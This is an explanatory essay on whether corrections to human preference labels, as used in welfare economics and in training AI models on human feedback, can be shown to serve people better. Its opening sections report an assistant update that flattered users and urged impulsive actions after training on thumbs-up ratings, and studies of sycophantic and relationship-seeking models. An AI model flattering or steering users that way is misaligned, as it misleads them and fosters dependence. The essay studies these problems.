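# Whether any criterion can certify a welfare label as bias-corrected

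## What a bias-corrected welfare label is and what certifying one would mean

A welfare label is a recorded judgment that one option serves a person better than another. That person can make the judgment, or someone else can make it for them. Economists use such judgments, mostly in the form of choices, to work out whether a policy leaves people better or worse off. Companies that build AI assistants use them as training data. A user or a paid rater says which of two answers is better, and the company adjusts its system to give more answers of that kind.

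People make these judgments in a hurry, on wrong information, or after flattery from a machine, so economists and developers both try to correct the judgments. A bias-corrected label is a welfare label that someone has changed, or collected again under different conditions, to remove the effect of a supposed error. The correction is worthwhile only if the new label reflects the person's interests better than the original did. That is hard to show because nobody has a separate record of those interests to compare the labels with.

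### From a judgment to a training signal

The standard way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

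The reward model gives each answer a number, r. Under the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, using no other information about the raters. If raters tend to pick whichever answer flatters them, flattering answers get high scores, and those scores are correct by the formula's standard.

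Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. Treating the scores as a measure of what people want requires three assumptions, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) spell out in *Position*: each rater has a preference about the answers, the task captures that preference, and pooling raters who disagree recovers the true signal. Treating the scores as a measure of what is good for people also requires assuming that the answer a rater prefers is the one that serves the user.

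Many comparisons don't need that last assumption. A rater who checks which of two proofs is correct, for example, is judging the proofs. A comparison becomes a welfare label when someone treats it as evidence of what serves a person, as developers do when the user has asked for advice about money, health or a relationship. Companies now also train on tasks that a computer can check and on feedback written by other AI models. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe human feedback as still central to this stage of training, and Lambert reports that the leading companies guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

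### Why developers distrust raw labels

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Small trials with users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response, launched the update, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI could not say how much each change had contributed. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight from then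 on.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments and personal decisions over to the AI. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. Approval fell well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and showed regret, but it stayed above average when they had visibly adopted a false belief, presumably because they had not noticed anything wrong.

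That evidence has limits. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may simply like to defer. They tested a model that turns preferences into a training signal on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting more strongly for the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so a flaw in raw labels does not necessarily carry over in full to the trained system.

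There are four common ways to correct a label:

- **Inform the rater.** Supply the fact that the rater lacked or misread, and ask again.
- **Wait for hindsight.** Ask once the outcome is known or, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did, after simulating one.
- **Ask an expert.** In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), for example, expert raters ranked replies to people seeking advice by their benefit in the long run.
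- **Filter for consistency.** Discard the labels of raters who contradict themselves, which in one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Each of these relies on a criterion, a rule for deciding which of several conflicting judgments to count as evidence of a person's interests. For instance, someone who waits for hindsight has decided to count the later judgment rather than the earlier one.

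### A loan and a bakery

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to pay for a $10,000 repair. Answer A recommends a loan at 2 percent a month, with everything due after a year. Answer B recommends putting the repair off and saving up. The user misreads the rate as 2 percent a year, expects to pay $200 in interest, and marks A as better. Compounded monthly, the interest is about $2,680. When someone points this out, the user marks B instead.

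Suppose a user asks whether to leave a salaried job to open a bakery. Answer A encourages the move and answer B stresses the risk. Both answers are factually accurate, and the user understands both correctly. At the time, the user leans towards A. If the bakery fails and the user loses their savings, they later say that B was the better answer. If the bakery thrives, they say that A was better, with far more conviction than they had at first.

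The loan label looks easy to correct by stating the rate clearly and keeping the second judgment. The bakery label looks harder to correct, because it is unclear which of the user's judgments is the biased one.

### Frames and constructed preferences

Correcting a label usually means deciding that some feature of the situation should not have made a difference. Economists call such a feature a frame. It changes what people choose, but the analyst assumes it does not affect their welfare. In a 2016 paper on welfare economics, the economist Bernheim gives the example of Norman, who has to order a sandwich or a salad for a lunch meeting a week away. His choice may depend on whether someone asks him at one o'clock, when he has just eaten, or at four, when he is hungry. The hour of asking does not change either meal, so it looks like a frame.

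Bernheim notes that Norman might care about what he orders and when he orders it, as well as about what he eats. In that case there is no frame, and his two orders do not conflict. But a planner then could not tell from those orders which lunch to order for him. Bernheim therefore recommends assuming that people care about the conditions of choosing only insofar as those conditions affect what they choose. He defends this working assumption as the least problematic route to a usable method, and it is reasonable in the lunch example.

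An AI developer can easily accept that the order in which two answers appear on the screen is a frame, but it is harder to accept that an answer's warmth is one. A developer who treats warmth as a frame will try to remove its influence from the labels, while a user who wanted comfort may feel that warmth was a large part of the answer's value.

There may also be no undistorted ranking to recover by removing an influence. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it in response to a question rather than retrieving it from a standing ranking. Bernheim finds this the most convincing account of inconsistent choice. A person can be worried about money, pleased about work and irritated by a mosquito bite at the same time, and combine these feelings into an overall judgment only when answering a question or making a decision. The next time, they may weigh the same feelings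 differently.

Constructed preferences can still carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. But when a preference is constructed, the person had no earlier ranking for a correction to restore. Whoever corrects the label has to choose which constructed preference to trust, and needs a reason for the choice.

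### Reliability, prediction and validity

People who argue that one set of labels is better than another tend to conflate three properties. A label is reliable if the person gives the same answer when asked again. It is predictive if it forecasts what the person will choose later. It is valid if it tracks the person's interests.

Reliability is the easiest to test and to mistake for validity. The user who misreads a monthly rate as a yearly one may well make the same mistake tomorrow and mark answer A both times. In a subtler example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, though at least one is not measuring what the developer intended.

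Predicting later approval is a more demanding test. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", so some participants talked to a chatty, self-disclosing companion and others to a cool, formal one. After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Labels from the first day therefore overstated later approval, and developers collect most of their labels at roughly that stage.

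Collecting labels later would fix that fault but would not make the labels valid. In the same trial, participants who had the relationship-seeking versions ended the month scoring about 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future than those who had the formal ones. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference between the two groups on measures of emotional and social health. A label built to forecast demand would have favored the relationship-seeking versions, and the forecast would have been accurate. Whether the lack of a discernible health difference counts against the label's validity depends on how well the health scales reflect a person's interests. Someone might value the company for its own sake, and a month is a short time to look for health effects.

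Later choices are also a poor outside check because using an AI can change the preferences of the person judging it. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants chose straight after the conversation, so the experiments alone cannot show that the shift lasts, though the month-long trial suggests that it might. Stable ratings are not an adequate check either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who talked to a sycophantic AI over three weeks consistently reported feeling more understood by it than other participants did by theirs, but this feeling was largely confined to the conversations and brought no downstream benefits.

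### Full, comparative and conditional certification

Certifying a corrected label means giving grounds for a claim about its validity, which can be stronger or weaker. Full certification shows that the label matches the person's interests. Comparative certification shows that the label is closer to those interests than the raw label is. Conditional certification shows that it is closer if a stated assumption about the person's interests holds.

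For a single choice between two answers, setting ties aside, full and comparative certification are equivalent. If the raw label is A and the corrected label is B, the corrected label is closer only if B serves the person better, and in that case it is right. Over many labels, a correction can meet the comparative standard without meeting the full one. Suppose a correction reverses 600 of 10,000 labels, and 400 of the reversals are right and 200 are wrong. The corrected set then has 200 more right labels than the raw set. The other 9,400 labels don't affect the comparison, even if many of them are wrong. In general, when a correction reverses n labels and k of the reversals are right, the number of right labels changes by 2k − n, so the correction helps whenever more than half of its reversals are right.

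A developer needs only comparative certification to prefer corrected labels to raw ones, because the alternative is the raw set, not a perfect one. But the developer still has to find k, and the 600 reversed labels are the cases in which two judgments conflict. A simple count can also mislead. If the 400 good reversals concern small purchases and the 200 bad ones concern people's jobs, the corrected set may be worse overall, and weighting the labels by what is at stake already requires a view about people's interests. Better labels also don't guarantee a better assistant, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

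Conditional certification is easier to get but less useful on its own. For the loan, the claim might be that if the repair's final cost is what matters to this user, the corrected label is closer to the user's interests than the raw one. This gives comparative certification to a developer who accepts the assumption, but a developer who rejects it has no reason yet to switch from the raw label. For the bakery, the assumption would have to specify which of the user's judgments counts, or provide another basis for ranking a steady salary against a shop that might fail.

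## The circle between mistakes and true preferences

Calling the bakery user's judgment a mistake requires a standard that the judgment fell short of. Many economists use the person's own true preferences as that standard, and count a choice as a mistake if it goes against them. This keeps the analyst's tastes out of the verdict, but as Bernheim and others have noticed, it can lead into a circle:

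1. A judgment is mistaken if it conflicts with the person's true preferences.
2. Nobody can observe true preferences directly, so an analyst has to infer them from the person's judgments.
3. Only judgments that are not mistaken are evidence of true preferences.
4. From 2 and 3, the analyst has to know which judgments are mistaken before inferring the preferences.
5. From 1, the analyst has to know the preferences before picking out the mistakes.

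So the analyst cannot identify either mistakes or true preferences first. Premise 3 is slightly too strong, because a mistaken judgment can still be informative if the analyst knows how far off it is, just as a scale that reads two kilos heavy is useful to someone who knows it does. But to know the size of an error, the analyst must already know the right answer in at least some cases.

### Circular definitions and circular evidence

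One problem is that the definitions are circular. If a "mistake" is a choice against true preference, and a "true preference" is whatever unmistaken choices reveal, the definitions can't determine which judgments are mistakes. For the loan user's two judgments, A and B, both definitions hold whether A is the mistake and B the true preference, or the reverse. With ten separate conflicts of this kind, there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to sort the judgments into mistakes and true preferences, and the definitions rule out none of them.

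That problem is easily solved by defining one of the two concepts without using the other. Bernheim does this by defining mistakes in terms of misunderstandings of the facts.

The other problem concerns evidence, and a new definition does not remove it. Suppose an analyst defines true preferences as the ranking a person would act on if they reasoned without error. This definition is not circular, but the analyst still has to find out what the ranking is. If the only evidence is the person's judgments, the analyst has to know which of them were free of error.

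Circular evidence prevents certification only when every reason for trusting the corrected judgment depends on having already accepted that judgment over its rival. In the loan example, some evidence is independent, because the contract states the interest rate whatever the user prefers.

### The problem of the criterion

The ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus raised the same difficulty about knowledge in general. People need an agreed criterion of truth to settle a dispute about what is true, but to agree on one they must first settle the dispute about which criterion is right. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the puzzle in the twentieth century by asking what we know and how we can tell whether we know it. We seem to need an answer to each question before we can answer the other.

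Someone who doesn't want to give up can start from clear cases and work out a rule from them. Chisholm did this, though he admitted that it begged the question. They can also start from a rule and apply it to the cases, or start with some of each and adjust both until they fit, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

**Starting from clear cases** works well for the loan. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize most talk of mistaken preferences but accept a similar case. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell exactly the same product, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff when the tariffs are complicated. We can reasonably call that a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs regardless of what any customer thinks of them. The loan is a little less clear, because borrowing gets the repair done sooner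 and the cheaper option isn't automatically better. But the user drops A on seeing the right rate, and that makes the case clear. If the user had kept A after learning that the interest would be $2,680, there would be little reason to correct the label. The bakery case is different because the user got nothing wrong at the time. People who find it obvious that leaving the job was a mistake usually know that the shop failed.

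**Starting from a rule** also works for the loan, but the loan fits more than one rule, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. One rule is to count the judgment made with the most information. Another is to count the judgment made with the information that was available when the person had to choose. Both favor B for the loan, because the correct rate was available all along. They give different answers for the bakery. Under the most-information rule, the later judgment counts, so the right label is B if the shop fails and A if it thrives. Under the available-information rule, the original judgment counts, so the right label is A either way.

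**Adjusting each to the other** has a well-documented example. The statistician Leonard Savage helped develop expected utility theory, on which a rational person weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. The economist Maurice Allais presented Savage with two choices:

- **Situation 1:** $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
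- **Situation 2:** an 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, with nothing otherwise.

Savage, like many people, took the certain sum in situation 1 and the larger prize in situation 2. No consistent set of values fits both choices. Let V be the value of $500,000, W the value of $2,500,000, and zero the value of winning nothing. Preferring the certain sum means that V > 0.10W + 0.89V, or 0.11V > 0.10W. Preferring the larger prize in situation 2 means that 0.10W > 0.11V.

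Savage then redescribed all four options as draws from the same hundred lottery tickets. In each situation, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so he ignored them. That left a choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he reversed his answer in situation 2, and he felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and his co-authors do not object to Savage doing this, but they see no reason to think his solution was the only correct one. He could have restored consistency by reversing his answer in situation 1 instead. He trusted his reaction to the redescribed choice more than his other reactions, but someone else might not.

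The same thing can happen with the bakery. One analyst is sure that people shouldn't stake their savings on a long shot, and so comes to distrust judgments made in excitement. Another, sure that people should try for the life they want, comes to distrust judgments made in the misery of a recent failure. Each ends up with a consistent set of rules and verdicts, and the two sets give opposite labels, though both analysts would still correct the loan label.

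### One pattern of choice, three accounts of welfare

More data about choices might seem to be the way out. Bernheim has an example in which a perfect model of someone's choices would not be enough. The person chooses from a menu by this procedure:

choose the option x with the highest s(x), among those for which u(x) is at least t

Here s and u are functions that give each option a number, and t is a threshold. Three analysts, Norman, Norma and their daughter Felicity, agree that the model is right. Norman takes u to be utility, or how good the option is for the person, and s to be salience, or how strongly it draws attention. On his reading, people choose the most eye-catching option that is good enough. Norma swaps the two, so on her reading people choose the best of the options they notice. Felicity thinks s and u are both preferences, which the person struggles to reconcile.

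Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an assistant offers three answers and the threshold is 4.

| Answer | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 |
| Q | 6 | 5 |
| R | 2 | 9 |

The user picks Q, because P falls below the threshold and Q beats R on s. Norman thinks R would have served the user best and P worst, and Norma thinks the opposite. Felicity regards Q as a compromise and can't rank P against R without deciding which preference matters more. If the assistant offers only P and R, the user picks R. Norman would keep that label and Norma would reverse it.

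Observing more choices could not settle the matter, because all three analysts predict the same choice from every menu. Asking users how they feel might help, but Bernheim expects such reports to rise with both functions, because attractive options also tend to be salient.

Bernheim does set one limit on what an analyst may claim. Suppose an economist insists that a man who never orders salad really prefers it and is held back by habit. Bernheim doesn't accept that this preference exists if the man wouldn't order salad in any setting. This limit excludes preferences that never show up in behavior, but it doesn't help with Norman and Norma, because s and u both affect what the user picks.

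An outside fact and an assumption about what people want can sometimes do better. Infante and his co-authors describe work by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who infer people's beliefs from their bets. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads three times, and someone would rather win $10 if the next toss is tails than win $10 if it is heads. If the $10 is worth the same to them either way, they must think tails is more likely. The coin is fair, so that belief is wrong, and an analyst can work out what they would have chosen with the right belief. This is conditional certification because it depends on the assumption about the $10, which hardly anyone would dispute, and on a fact about the coin that is independent of the person's choices.

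### Bias that behavior cannot reveal

Developers usually know less than Norman and Norma, because they have to guess at the model as well as its interpretation. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user's choices alone are sometimes not enough to tell whether the user is biased.

In their setup, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed chance of success that the user has to learn from experience. At each turn the user draws a plausible success rate for every option at random from their current beliefs, then takes the option with the highest draw. This is a standard learning method known as Thompson sampling. An unbiased user sees each outcome as it is. A biased user takes a success for a success with probability h, and a failure for a success with probability f. If an option really succeeds at rate m, the biased user experiences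 a success rate of

h·m + f·(1 − m)

Suppose two options succeed 40 and 60 percent of the time, and a user notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then perceives success rates of 70 and 80 percent. An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs, whose options actually succeed 70 and 80 percent of the time, perceives the same rates. Both users therefore make each sequence of choices with the same probability, however long they are observed. When Biechy and colleagues gave statistical classifiers up to 800 choices per simulated user, the classifiers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of user apart.

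In that example, the better option still looks better despite the bias. But if h is 0.3 and f is 0.7, the experienced rates are 54 percent for the worse option and 46 percent for the better one, so the user comes to favor the worse option. An observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish this user from an unbiased one who has found the better option. Reversing the label would help the biased user but harm the unbiased one.

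The result assumes that the observer cannot see the outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who could see them learned which kind of user it was watching. The loan's outcome is visible in this way, because anyone can calculate the interest. A developer might find out that the bakery closed, but not whether the user would have been better off never trying.

Biechy and colleagues also propose an intervention to expose confirmation bias. A user with this bias tends to disregard failures of an option they already believe in, so the observer makes that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two kinds of user almost completely when the observer dictated the choices, and 27 were enough when users chose freely.

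The test is guaranteed to work only if users follow Thompson sampling, start with the same beliefs and are already confident in the option under test, and if biased users increasingly disregard failures as their confidence grows. The observer also has to know what kind of bias to look for. If a user misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures look the same to that user as to an unbiased one, so the observer can't use the test to tell the two apart.

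The observer is also assumed to know what counts as failure for this user, and this assumption matters more for welfare labels. Someone who keeps a bakery open through a run of losses may be ignoring the evidence, or may care about something other than profit. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a bias is not the same as correcting it or making anyone better off. They also think that 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive in real use, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users.

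### Whether there is a true preference to find

Norman and Norma disagree about which function records the person's true preference, but both assume the person has one. The same assumption underlies much of behavioral welfare economics. The field's usual method, preference purification, treats inconsistent choices as the result of errors and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* describes the error-free chooser as having full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

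Infante and colleagues object that this works only if removing the errors would leave preferences that don't change with the context. They call this assumption the inner rational agent, because it amounts to treating a person as a perfectly consistent chooser inside a shell of faulty psychology. In one experiment they cite, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug and then considered selling it valued it at $7.12. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but this doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

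Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but none of his limits of memory, attention, intelligence or willpower. The display would not influence SuperReasoner if the reasons for cake and fruit made one of them better overall. But he may know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake and still find that neither is better overall. He would then break no rule of good reasoning by taking the more prominent one.

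An economist could reply that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. In that case, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. Infante and his co-authors answer that a ranking invented by an imaginary being is hardly a preference Joe had all along.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defense of purification was one of the critics' targets, replied in the same journal. *On the Econ within* (Hausman 2016) questions their claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis, as well as their doubts about the evidence for these preferences and about using them in policy. His counterexample is a Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show, without imagining a perfect reasoner inside Joe, that health matters more to him than sweets and that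 he would prefer the fruit if he weren't making a mistake.

The rejoinder *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds detail to the story. Joe now also believes that small pleasures matter and that there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted finding that he had brought only enough money for fruit. Hausman's conclusion follows only if Joe reasons better at the mirror than at the counter, and nothing in the story shows that he does. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self won't help if his answer depends on where he is when asked.

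Hausman had also suggested finding out what people prefer by presenting the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that psychologists have found no such neutral method. For example, people can be asked to choose between two options or to price each one. Both methods look neutral, but for some pairs they give systematically different rankings.

The rejoinder is convincing about their Joe, but Hausman's inference looks much better for someone who always regrets bingeing except during the few minutes at the counter. Infante and his co-authors claim only that there is no general reason to expect context-free preferences. Particular people may still have them about particular things, as most people presumably do about paying less interest on the same loan. The bakery user, who has to weigh security against ambition, may well be more like Joe.

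Later work has mostly looked for a more modest version of purification. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, agrees that calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness, but he argues that the purified preferences in *Nudge* don't fit with the finding that people lack a stable ranking of their options. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, accepts that true preferences may sometimes depend on context but sees no need to give them up as a standard. Abrahamson argues that whether economists may correct an inconsistency depends on its source, which they should therefore identify. They would have good reason to discount Joe's choice of cake if he took it because he never saw the fruit, but it's much less clear that anything went wrong if he saw both and felt differently about them that day.

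Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, considers it untenable to define welfare by what people would want with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. Fumagalli instead defends a definition based on the preferences people can form with accurate information and careful judgment. These preferences may be partly inconsistent, and how much information they require may vary from one choice to another. This standard is more realistic than SuperReasoner, and it handles the loan. It is less useful for the bakery, where the user had accurate information from the start. And if the requirements can vary, someone has to decide how strict to be in each case, which brings back the problem of choosing a criterion.

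In the most recent criticism, *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) allows that purified preferences could be the ones a person ought to have, given their own desires and the requirements of rationality, even if they don't already exist inside that person. Thoma also accepts, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires a complete and consistent ranking. But it doesn't follow that there is a particular ranking for an economist to find. Suppose someone is choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one near the countryside. They take the small flat after an annoying journey, and the large one after seeing pictures of nature at the estate agent's. Rationality may require them to make up their mind, but neither rationality nor their existing desires need determine which flat they choose. Until they make up their mind, there may be no fact about which flat is better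 for them by their own standards.

The bakery user may be in this position too. There can still be practical reasons to fill the gap. In an example from Infante and colleagues, a doctor must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor can fit a consistent set of preferences to those answers to reach a decision, without believing that the patient secretly held them. Thoma sees two ways to avoid the fallacy. Economists can accept that some options have no definite ranking, or they can justify a precise ranking on objective grounds, but then they are no longer measuring only what the person wants.

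## Defining a mistake as a misunderstanding of the facts

Bernheim tries to avoid the circularity by counting a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and would choose differently with a correct understanding of them. An analyst can often check for such a misunderstanding without knowing what the person wants.

### Judgments about ends and judgments about means

The definition builds on a distinction between direct judgments, which are about things a person cares about for their own sake, and indirect judgments, which are about the means of getting them. In Bernheim's example, Norma must choose between two closed boxes. The red one contains apples and the yellow one contains pears. She looked inside both earlier but now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box and ends up with the fruit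 she likes least.

Norma's ranking of the fruits is a direct judgment, and it is not mistaken. Her ranking of the boxes is an indirect judgment, and it is mistaken because she has forgotten what is in them. Bernheim would defer to people's direct judgments, and to their indirect judgments when they have the facts right.

Bernheim also claims that behavioral economics has only ever found fault with indirect judgments. When an economist complains that people like something too much, Bernheim thinks that usually either the people have misjudged the consequences or the economist has a different idea of a good life. In the second case, Bernheim sees no objective reason to prefer the economist's idea.

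### Two conditions for a mistake

For Bernheim, a choice is a mistake only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The person chose on a picture of the options or their outcomes that conflicts with information available to them. Bernheim calls this characterization failure.
2. Some other available option is one the person would choose instead in a setting without characterization failure.

The first condition is not enough by itself, because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma liked pears more than apples, the yellow box would have been the better choice even though she was wrong about the bananas. The second condition is not enough either, since people often choose differently on different occasions without misunderstanding anything.

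Bernheim's other main example, from his work with the economist Antonio Rangel, is an American pedestrian in London who looks only to the left and steps in front of a bus. Almost everyone would call this a mistake. Bernheim bases that judgment on what the pedestrian does and says, without starting from a guess about his wishes. The pedestrian looked the wrong way, might explain afterwards that it had seemed safe to cross, and waits for the traffic when he looks both ways. Like many visitors, he knew that British traffic comes from the right, so characterization failure includes knowing a fact and not using it.

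Because the first condition includes the words "available to them", someone who takes a good bet and loses has not made a mistake, since nobody could have known the result. Bernheim in effect adopts the available-information rule, which counts the bakery user's original judgment whether or not the shop survives.

An analyst can discard a mistaken choice without knowing what the person wrongly believed. In Norma's case, the analyst only needs to know that she had forgotten the pears and would have taken the red box if she had remembered them. The analyst doesn't have to work out how far off her choice was.

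Researchers can establish the first condition in several ways. The simplest is to ask Norma what is in the boxes before she chooses. Her remarks afterwards can also help if they are specific. "I wish I had picked the red box" could mean that she has changed her mind, whereas "I forgot there were pears in this one" identifies the error. Researchers can also study attention and memory directly, for instance by tracking eye movements to see whether people skip the lower items on a list.

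An analyst can sometimes remove the source of confusion without giving people any information. Bernheim returns to the people who think tails is due after a run of heads, and suggests giving the sides of the coin new names before every toss, such as "cats" and "dogs", without revealing which is which. The odds and prizes stay the same, but the bettor no longer has a streak to misread. Bernheim would therefore use bets on the renamed coin to judge bets on the ordinary coin.

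### Two descriptions of $24

Bernheim's main worked example concerns compound interest. Norman can buy either of two assets. One is a $10 investment that grows by 6 percent a day, compounded daily, and pays out after 15 days. The other is a promise of $24 in 15 days. They are the same asset, give or take a few cents:

$10 × 1.06^15 ≈ $23.97

Suppose the most Norman would pay is p* = $15 for the first offer and q* = $18 for the second. He is inconsistent, but that doesn't yet show that he has made an error. The phrase "6 percent a day" may draw his attention to growth, while "in 15 days" may draw it to the wait. He could understand both offers perfectly and still weigh money against waiting a little differently each time. If his preference is constructed, $15 and $18 may both be sincere answers.

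A comprehension test is meant to separate these possibilities. Suppose Norman can't calculate compound interest and adds 60 cents a day instead, so he expects the first asset to pay $19. The analyst then has a reason to distrust his $15 valuation that doesn't apply to his $18 valuation, because the second offer requires no calculation. Bernheim would drop the first valuation and keep the second.

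With $18 as the standard, the analyst can put a price on the error. Norman loses out whenever the first asset costs between $15 and $18, because he turns down something worth more to him than its price. At a price just above $15 he misses out on almost $3, and no other price costs him more. His maximum loss is therefore

|q* − p*| = |18 − 15| = $3

The same formula works if he values the first asset too highly. If he would pay up to $21 for it, at worst he pays $21 for something worth $18 to him.

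An analyst who knows which prices Norman is likely to face can also calculate an expected loss. If every price from $0 to $24 is equally likely, the price falls between $15 and $18 one time in eight. The average loss in that range is $1.50, so the expected loss is about 19 cents. Doubling the gap between the valuations would quadruple the expected loss, since Norman would lose out twice as often and by twice as much on average.

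### A lesson that raised test scores without improving choices

In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used this method to test whether financial education improves people's decisions. They recruited 504 people through an online labor market in 2014. Some watched a video about compound interest, based on a popular investment guide, and a control group watched one about index funds. Everyone then valued ten future payments of $12 to $20, due in 36 or 72 days, by choosing between each payment and various sums now. They valued each payment twice, described once as a plain sum and once as an investment growing at a daily rate, without being told that the two were equivalent. Finally, they answered five test questions on compound interest.

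Two other groups watched shorter versions of the video. One version kept the practical instruction, including a rule of thumb for estimating how fast money doubles, but left out the encouragement. The other kept a basic explanation and the encouragement, such as a remark attributed to Einstein about the power of compound interest.

In 2018 the researchers ran a second experiment with 401 people. This time the lesson included six practice questions with automatic feedback, which pointed out when someone had probably calculated simple interest by mistake. The table gives the average results. The gap is the absolute difference between a person's two valuations of the same payment.

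| Group | Test score | Value of $1, described as an investment | Value of $1, described plainly | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, control | 39% | 59¢ | 72¢ | 24.4¢ |
| 2014, full video | 68% | 73¢ | 73¢ | 22.9¢ |
| 2014, instruction only | 65% | 63¢ | 72¢ | 22.0¢ |
| 2014, mostly encouragement | 49% | 78¢ | 78¢ | 19.8¢ |
| 2018, control | 37% | 60¢ | 73¢ | 25.7¢ |
| 2018, video with practice | 69% | 75¢ | 80¢ | 18.6¢ |

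The 2014 video raised test scores by 29 percentage points, and viewers put a higher value on investments that offered compound growth, which people tend to underestimate. The video was a success by these usual measures, but the average gap hardly changed, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

This happened because the video raised valuations whether or not they were too low. About 60 percent of the control group's valuations were too low by the plain-description standard, and the rest were accurate or too high. Suppose one person undervalues a dollar by 25 cents and another overvalues it by 25 cents. If a video adds 15 cents to both valuations, the first person is off by 10 cents and the second by 40, so the average error is still 25 cents.

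The cut-down video with only the instruction taught people nearly as much as the full video but had no clear effect on their valuations. The one with only the encouragement taught them much less, yet it raised their valuations at least as much as the full video did. It also narrowed the gap a little, which Ambuehl and colleagues attribute to luck. So a smaller gap doesn't prove that people understand the offer better.

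The lesson with practice narrowed the average gap by 28 percent. It raised the valuations of people who would have set them too low and left the others much as they were. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) again conclude that only one of the two lessons reduced the severity of people's errors, although both look equally good by the usual measures.

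All of these results depend on treating the plain valuation as the right one, which Ambuehl and colleagues initially assume. But their participants valued a dollar due in 36 days at only about 75 cents, so they may have been unduly impatient or may not have trusted the researchers to pay. The researchers answer that, under certain conditions, such errors multiply all of a person's gaps by roughly the same factor. Suppose someone gives the future half the weight they should and thinks there is an 80 percent chance of being paid, when payment is certain. Their true losses are then 1 / (0.5 × 0.8), or 2.5, times the measured ones, with or without the lesson. A lesson that cuts the measured loss by 28 percent therefore cuts the true loss by about 28 percent too.

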